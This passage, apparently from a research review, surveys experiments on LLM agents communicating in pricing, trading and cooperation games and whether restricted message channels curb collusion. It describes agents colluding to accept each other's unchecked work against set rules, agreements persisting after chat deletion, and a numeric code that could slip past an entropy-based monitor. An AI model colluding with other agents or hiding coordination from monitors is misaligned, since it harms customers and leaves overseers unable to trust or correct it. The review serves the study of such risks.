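When Qwen3-8B traders could see each other's orders, 71 percent of their messages proposed or referred to acting together. Across both Qwen3-8B versions, the classifier found only one conditional message, in which the sender said it would adjust its order to the other trader's reaction. Mistral-7B traders wrote more conditional messages, but these were mostly taunts or promises to trade in the opposite direction. None threatened a rival that traded more than agreed.

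The messages did change trading, but in the wrong direction for a cartel. Converting the reported index back into orders gives:

| Traders | Order without messages | Order with messages | Profit without messages | Profit with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, orders visible | 0.96 | 1.86 | −0.1 | −15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, only total visible | 0.91 | 1.56 | 0.3 | −5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, orders visible | 0.92 | 1.12 | −22.3 | −98.0 |

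(Orders are per trader and per unit of value. Profits are multiples of the competitive profit.)

Both versions with Qwen3-8B moved clearly further from the cartel's 0.53. Mistral-7B's orders changed by no more than the margin of error, but its losses grew sharply. The messages suggest why. One trader wrote, "V is positive. Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit," where V is the asset's value. Buying together raises the price both traders pay. In the first version, 44 percent of messages proposed trading more, while 25 percent proposed trading less, mostly because the asset's value was zero and there was nothing to gain.

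So a count of messages about coordination would have flagged traders who were competing harder than was good for them. A fixed menu of messages might even help such weak agents collude if one of its few entries were "both trade less", a plan they rarely found in free text. Nobody has tested this, and the opposite happened with Cooper and Kühn's students, who colluded more when they could chat.

The lack of response to cheating is well established only for the Qwen3-8B traders. The estimate for the Mistral-7B traders is too imprecise to rule out that they punished it.

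These results are weak evidence about stronger agents. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts in the pricing market, but Tran and Yu never gave it a message channel. An agent that can already enforce high prices might use free text to agree on them more often than in two sessions out of eight.

### Closing the channel after agents have cooperated

A designer may notice a problem only after agents have been writing freely for a while. Fonseca and Normann found that agreements among people often survived after they lost the channel. Cahyono tested how hard it is to undo cooperation between AI agents, but in a game about checking work rather than setting prices.

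Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code and then judge whether the other did its task correctly. The rules allow each agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so following the rules means rejecting everything. But agents earn points for judging correctly, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept anyway.

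Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under several conditions. Each of three models contributed 15 pairs. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
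| Reward ends without notice, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward ends without notice, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, but once collusion had started, it didn't need the reward to continue. Only deleting all memory ended it in every model. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, limiting memory to the last two episodes also stopped it at once. With a five-episode limit, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

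Deleting old chat was much less reliable, even for pairs that had made a deal in it. Only nine of the 45 pairs began colluding with an explicit agreement. In the others, at least one agent had started to relax the rule on its own. Among Gemini pairs, those with an explicit agreement kept colluding in 22 of 23 episodes after losing their chat, compared with 11 of 50 for the rest. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreements elsewhere, such as in the reasons they recorded for their verdicts. The first figure comes from only five pairs, but it suggests that a deal can survive the deletion of the messages in which it was made.

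These agents did not need the threat of punishment to keep accepting. After the reward had ended, Cahyono replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. The newcomers rejected everything, but the remaining agents still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model. The remaining agents had apparently learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence. Sellers who keep prices high for fear of retaliation might respond differently to a new partner or a closed channel.

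Cahyono also removed the channel's 200-character limit so that agents could send complete logs, then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Longer messages solved the problem that the limit had helped cause. A fixed vocabulary could do harm among agents that are supposed to check each other if it keeps them from sending the evidence a proper check requires.

A small trial with ten GPT-6-Luna pairs came closer to testing a closed channel. When no messages or logs could get through, agents that had been colluding accepted work in only 4 of 60 verdicts, compared with 50 of 60 in another trial with the same pairs and an open channel. But these agents depended on messages for all their evidence about each other's work, whereas sellers who lose their channel can still see each other's prices.

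Erasing sellers' memories may not help customers either. In a pilot, Cahyono put pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers that could not send messages in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Three of the five pairs settled at collusive prices and kept them for the next ten periods. When Cahyono replaced both sellers with fresh copies with no memory of earlier periods, prices left the collusive range almost immediately, but only because the new sellers started above the monopoly price.

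## What AI agents do with restricted channels

Replacing free text with numbers made some AI agents cooperate less and others far more. Buscemi and colleagues found this by having pairs of agents play four simple games under several kinds of communication. These are the payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (penalties) | 1 each | 5 for the cooperator, 0 for the other | 3 each |
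| Stag hunt | 4 each | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 2 each |
| Snowdrift | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the other | 0 each |
| Harmony | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 1 each |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the one-round pricing game, in which undercutting is more profitable whatever the rival does. In the harmony game, cooperating is always better. In the other two games, the best choice depends on what the other agent does.

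Before choosing, the agents could write freely in English, send exactly ten numbers, or send nothing. The numbers were decimal in some games and hexadecimal (base 16, which adds the digits A to F) in others. Buscemi and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they asked each agent for ten random numbers without mentioning a message. In the other, a program inserted random numbers where the messages would have been.

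Each agent had instructions to be either cooperative or selfish and didn't know which the other was. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model: GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The experiment covered eight kinds of communication (counting decimal and hexadecimal separately), three pairings of personalities, four games and four models. Each of these 384 combinations was played 50 times as a single-round game and 20 times as a ten-round game, for a total of 26,880 games.

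### Opposite effects in different models

These are some of the largest differences, given as the share of choices that were cooperative:

| Model | Pair | Game | With free text | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One cooperative, one selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | 0.53 | 0.19 (numbers) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | 0.18 | 0.96 (numbers) |
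| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 0.02 | 0.53 (decimal messages) |
| GPT-4o | Both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 0.14 | 0.00 (silence) |
| Mistral Large | Both selfish | Harmony, ten rounds | 0.30 | 0.00 (numbers or silence) |

(Figures for ten-round games are from the last round. In the first, second and last rows, "numbers" includes the random ones.)

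Suppose these agents were sellers, and cooperating meant keeping prices high. Limiting their messages to numbers would have helped the customers of GPT-4o sellers but hurt the customers of DeepSeek-V3 sellers.

The DeepSeek agents seem to have cooperated by default, not necessarily by using the numbers to coordinate. In the last round, selfish pairs cooperated at least 88 percent of the time with every kind of number, including those a program had inserted. They seem to have stopped mainly when they could write to each other. The instructions may explain part of this, because agents writing freely were told to treat the scenario as real and to be convincing. In one game, a selfish GPT-4o agent answered an offer to cooperate by arguing that neither should, since they couldn't trust each other.

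Even meaningless numbers could change behaviour. In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59 percent of the time when a program inserted random numbers, compared with 95 percent otherwise. Other combinations of agents and games barely changed with the kind of communication. For example, GPT-4o agents cooperated about equally often under every kind in single rounds of snowdrift.

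The ten-round games provide little evidence about collusion sustained by punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents were told that only the last round's penalty would count, and they knew when that round would be. An agent could not harm the other in the first nine rounds and had no chance to retaliate after the tenth.

### Patterns in the numbers

To find out whether the numbers were more than noise, Buscemi and colleagues used an index based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

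$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}$$

Here m is how many different numbers appeared, and p_i is the share of all the numbers sent that were the i-th one. The index is 1 if they all appeared equally often and close to 0 if one of them dominated. With two numbers, one making up 90 percent of the total, it is 0.47. These are the ranges for GPT-4o across the four games:

| Source of the numbers | One round | Ten rounds |
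|---|---|---|
| Agents, as decimal messages | 0.39–0.50 | 0.21–0.62 |
| Agents, as hexadecimal messages | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.88 |
| Agents, asked for random decimals | 0.96 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Program, random decimals | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In all four models, the agents' numbers were less random than the program's, even when the agents were told to send random ones. The decimal messages were the most repetitive, mainly because agents copied numbers from the payoffs. In 18 of 50 single-round snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and the selfish one sent ten 5s. Each would earn 3 if both cooperated, and the selfish agent would earn 5 if only the other agent cooperated.

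This looks like a code in which each agent names the outcome it wants, but the messages didn't reveal what the agents would do. In 18 stag hunt games, cooperative GPT-4o agents sent ten 4s and received ten 3s. They then hunted the stag in nine of those games and hares in the other nine. In one prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent sent the Fibonacci series from 1 to 55, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The selfish agent recognised the pattern and replied with the same series from 2 to 144, but then refused to cooperate.

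The agents were following instructions to send these numbers, so the study doesn't show whether they would invent a numerical code without being asked. Buscemi and colleagues called the numbers covert communication in an earlier version from January 2026, which reported results only for GPT-4o, but the agents weren't hiding anything by sending numbers as instructed.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest monitoring AI agents by comparing their messages with random ones. This would catch a long run of 5s but could miss a more efficient code. If A and B used their 64 three-day sequences equally often to name 64 prices, the index would be 1, the same as for random messages. A low index is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a high one doesn't show that the channel is harmless.

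### Whether the other agent responds

A pattern matters for coordination only if the receiver reacts to it. Buscemi and colleagues labelled each message by its most frequent number and measured how much this label, F, revealed about the receiver's action, A. They used mutual information:

$$I(F;A) = \sum_{f,a} p(f,a)\log_2\frac{p(f,a)}{p(f)\,p(a)}$$

This is zero if knowing the message doesn't help to predict the action. To find out how large it could be by chance, they shuffled the messages among games 300 times and recalculated it each time. The table shows how many combinations of model, game, pairing and number format had a significant link:

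| Source of the numbers | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, as messages | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents, asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Program | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

About 5 percent of tests would be significant by chance. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that agents responded to each other's numbers, but not to noise, when making decisions.

Another explanation is possible because the test combines the data from both agents in a pair. One agent could always send 3s and cooperate while the other always sends 5s and doesn't, with each ignoring the other's messages. The agent receiving 5s would then always cooperate and the agent receiving 3s never would, which gives the highest possible mutual information between messages received and actions, 1 bit. The test would count this link as a response to the messages, because shuffling all the messages together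 breaks it.

In each row, 32 of the possible combinations pair a cooperative agent with a selfish one, which is more than the number of significant results in any row. Buscemi and colleagues don't give the results by pairing, so the significant results could all come from these mixed pairs, and the table is weaker evidence of a response than it first appears. The Fibonacci exchange is clearer evidence that an agent can read the other's numbers, but it is a single case and the agents didn't cooperate.

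### One word before a stag hunt

Agents made better use of a very small channel when they could send an ordinary word through it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a stag hunt. Hunting the stag earned each agent 10 if all four did it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hares always earned 3. Letting each agent broadcast one word before choosing raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 percent.

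Another version of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports 96.7 percent cooperation when agents could send a word, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both versions found no cooperation without messages in groups that mixed Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Groups that included models from the same family cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without messages and every time when they could send a word. Similar agents may need less communication, as with the sellers that opened at identical prices because they shared a model.

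The agents could broadcast any word, but they soon settled on a few. "Stag" made up 73 percent of the messages in rounds when they cooperated. Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because neither word names an action. A fixed vocabulary that included "stag" might therefore have worked about as well as a free choice of word, but one limited to vague encouragement might not have. For sellers, the equivalent of "stag" would be a price.

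Sellers would also find it harder to believe one another, because a seller that says "raise" and plans to undercut profits when its rival believes it. In this stag hunt, an agent that plans to hunt hares earns 3 whether or not the others believe it will hunt the stag, so they have little reason to suspect a lie when it says "stag". They also don't need to be very confident. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is more than a 30 percent chance that all three others will, so if the others decide independently, each has to be only about 67 percent likely to join in.

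### False signals and limits on who can listen

One dishonest agent was enough to make the signal much less effective. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same game in five-round trials, with one agent that always said "stag" but always hunted hares. The other agents hunted the stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, but only 43 percent of the time in the second.

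Models reacted differently to the lie. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 agents hunted hares for the rest of the trial every time. Llama agents did this in 3 of 13 trials and Qwen agents in 2 of 15. Llama and Qwen agents earned an average of 0.45 points a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 agents earned 2.42. El Mir and colleagues treat persisting and giving up as stable types, but GPT-4o doesn't fit neatly into either. Its agents gave up in every trial with groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 trials with groups of five or six.

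If sellers behaved like the Qwen and Llama agents, a rival could undercut them repeatedly without starting a price war. But the stag hunt can't show whether the other models would deter cheating. The dishonest agent earned 3 a round whatever the others did, so the agents that gave up protected themselves but couldn't punish it.

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see each word, without any dishonest agents. In some trials they told the agents about the limit, and in others they didn't. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag:

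| Who saw each word | Agents knew | Agents didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Only two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| A central agent saw all the words, the others only its word | 0% | 80% |

In the middle row, each agent saw two words from the other three players in both versions. The agents' knowledge of the channel therefore mattered more than the missing word. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who knew about the limit worried about the players they couldn't hear from.

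Agents who didn't know about the limit also didn't know how many players there were. This difference between the two versions probably had its own effect, since agents cooperated more in the second version even when everyone saw every word. An agent that receives two words and doesn't know there are four players may assume it has heard from everyone.

If sellers reacted in the same way, a designer might weaken collusion by telling them that they can't hear all their rivals. But these limits controlled who heard each message and left the agents free to choose any words. Telling two sellers that they share the same short list of allowed messages might not worry them, because each would still receive every message the other sent.

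### One sentence before each round

One-sentence messages made some small models' behaviour much steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had 19,200 pairs of agents play ten-round games of the same four types, with somewhat different payoffs. Half the pairs exchanged a sentence before each round, and the other half stayed silent. The agents weren't told when the game would end. They ran on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models.

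Silent agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time. Agents choosing at random, with a fixed probability p of cooperating in each round, would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 percent. Many of the silent agents instead alternated between the two actions, and 91.5 percent of the silent Qwen 2.5 agents switched after every round. With messages, the average switching rate fell to 18.9 percent. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

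When agents could exchange messages, switching fell by 83 points for Qwen 2.5 and 74 for Granite 3.3, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. Lorè and colleagues note that a habit of not repeating the previous answer would explain the alternation. For Qwen and Granite, exchanging messages may mostly have interrupted this habit. The effect also depended on how the instructions presented the game. In a few games with a social or team setting, messages made Gemma or Falcon agents switch more often.

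To separate what a message says from the mere presence of text, Lorè and colleagues replayed saved games with the latest message changed or removed. They then calculated how much each version reduced the model's expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message:

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
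| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

(Negative figures mean more switching.)

Qwen responded to the content of its partner's messages. A real message reduced its switching by 21 points more than unrelated text that seemed to come from the partner. Falcon was about as steady after unrelated text as after a real message. Granite's large improvement in the full games can't have come mainly from the latest message, which had almost no effect by itself. The improvement probably built up over several rounds, as each message affected later actions.

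The same words could also have opposite effects, depending on what the partner had just done. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch after the partner had cooperated, but 24 points less likely after the partner had refused to cooperate. A menu entry might likewise have different effects after a price rise and after a price cut, whatever the designer meant by it.

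Steadier behaviour could help colluding sellers, because each could more easily predict what the other would do. But Lorè and colleagues only compared agents that could exchange sentences with agents that couldn't communicate, so their results don't show whether a fixed menu of messages would have steadied the agents as much.

### A proposed menu for sellers

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) specify a menu of messages with preset meanings for AI sellers but report no results from it. Their market has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, who trade for ten rounds. High-quality items sell for $8 and cost $4 to make, while low-quality items sell for $3 and cost $2. Buyers learn an item's quality only after paying. A seller therefore earns $4 by selling a high-quality item honestly and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality.

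Under the proposal, each seller would tell the others its plan before each round or stay silent. It could announce that it will be truthful, that it will pass off low quality as high, or that it will sell high quality at the low price to build a reputation. Lei and colleagues would then check whether sellers do what they announced and whether they respond to other sellers' announcements. They would also look for pairs of sellers that both announce deception and then carry it out.

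Sellers in the market Lei and colleagues ran had nothing to gain by colluding, because buyers bought every item on sale and one seller's choices never affected another's profit. With a production budget of $18 a round, a seller could earn $54 by passing off nine low-quality items as high-quality or $16 by selling four high-quality ones honestly, whatever its rivals did. Lei and colleagues also plan a version with scarcer demand, in which sellers would compete for buyers' money. But the fixed prices would rule out price fixing, and the proposal doesn't include a comparison with free-text messages.

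In some of the completed runs, sellers could write freely to each other after a planted message about higher platform fees, a price war or a debt. Those sellers misrepresented 7 to 10 items per run on average, compared with 46 in runs without a planted message. Free text evidently didn't lead to a conspiracy against buyers, but it is unclear whether it made sellers more honest, because the planted messages could have changed their behaviour and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether sellers in the other runs could also write to each other.

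### The cost to useful work

The stag hunts also give a rough idea of what designers could lose by restricting agents that are supposed to work together. In El Mir and colleagues' ordinary games, where each agent could send one freely chosen word, agents averaged 8.0 points a round. Hunting hares guaranteed 3 points, and perfect cooperation earned 10, so agents with one word got about 71 percent of the possible gain over the safe choice. When agents knew that only their neighbours could see their word, they averaged 2.4 points, less than if they had all hunted hares.

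Messages can also help when cooperating carries no risk. In a version of their work that included GPT-4o and o1-preview, Madmoun and Lahlou used a game in which four agents could contribute to a shared pot. The pot was multiplied by four and divided equally, so an agent that contributed got its contribution back and each of the others gained the same amount. The agents cooperated only when they could communicate, and then they always did, which raised their average payoff from 192 to 480. Blocking the channel would have removed most of this gain without preventing any harm.

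A single word works for these tasks because the agents only have to agree on one action. The agents that used a shared forum to divide up a search for security flaws had much more to tell each other, and those reviewing code needed to exchange complete logs. A fixed vocabulary for this work would need messages for assigning tasks and a way to attach evidence, and colluding agents could use these too.

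A tiny vocabulary can be more useful if false messages carry a penalty. In some of Lei and colleagues' runs, a seller could mark an item with a guarantee. If the seller passed off a low-quality item and the buyer challenged the guarantee, the seller lost $8. When buyers challenge false guarantees with probability p, the expected profit from deception is 6 − 8p, which is less than the honest profit of 4 once p is above 1/4. With guarantees, deceptive sales fell from 46 to 14 per run. The sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

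The penalty alone can't explain this improvement. Buyers bought everything offered, so a dishonest seller could have left off the guarantee and kept the full $6. The instructions for these runs also warned sellers about the consequences of misleading claims, which may have made them more honest in general. Even so, the experiment shows that trade can improve when sellers can send buyers a yes-or-no signal, and such a signal need not let sellers talk to each other.

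### Comparing a menu with free text

None of these experiments measures what customers would pay if AI sellers had a menu instead of free text. In the stag hunts and the other simple games, nobody outside the group loses when the agents cooperate. The only menu with preset meanings is the one that Lei and colleagues propose. The market studies by Agrawal and colleagues and by Tran and Yu compared free text with silence, not with a menu. Cooper and Kühn's students left the threats on their menu unused, while free messages hurt the traders in Tran and Yu's market, so a menu could lead to higher or lower prices than free text.

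A useful pricing experiment would test the same sellers with no messages, with a fixed menu of messages, and with free text. It would need several models, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed in opposite directions when Buscemi and colleagues replaced text with numbers. Because Mistral reacted to random numbers and Falcon to unrelated text, some sellers should receive random menu entries to check whether any effect comes from the messages' meaning. The experimenter should also vary whether sellers know that their messages are limited, and leave open the other channels they would have in practice, such as messages to buyers, because the menu would not restrict those.
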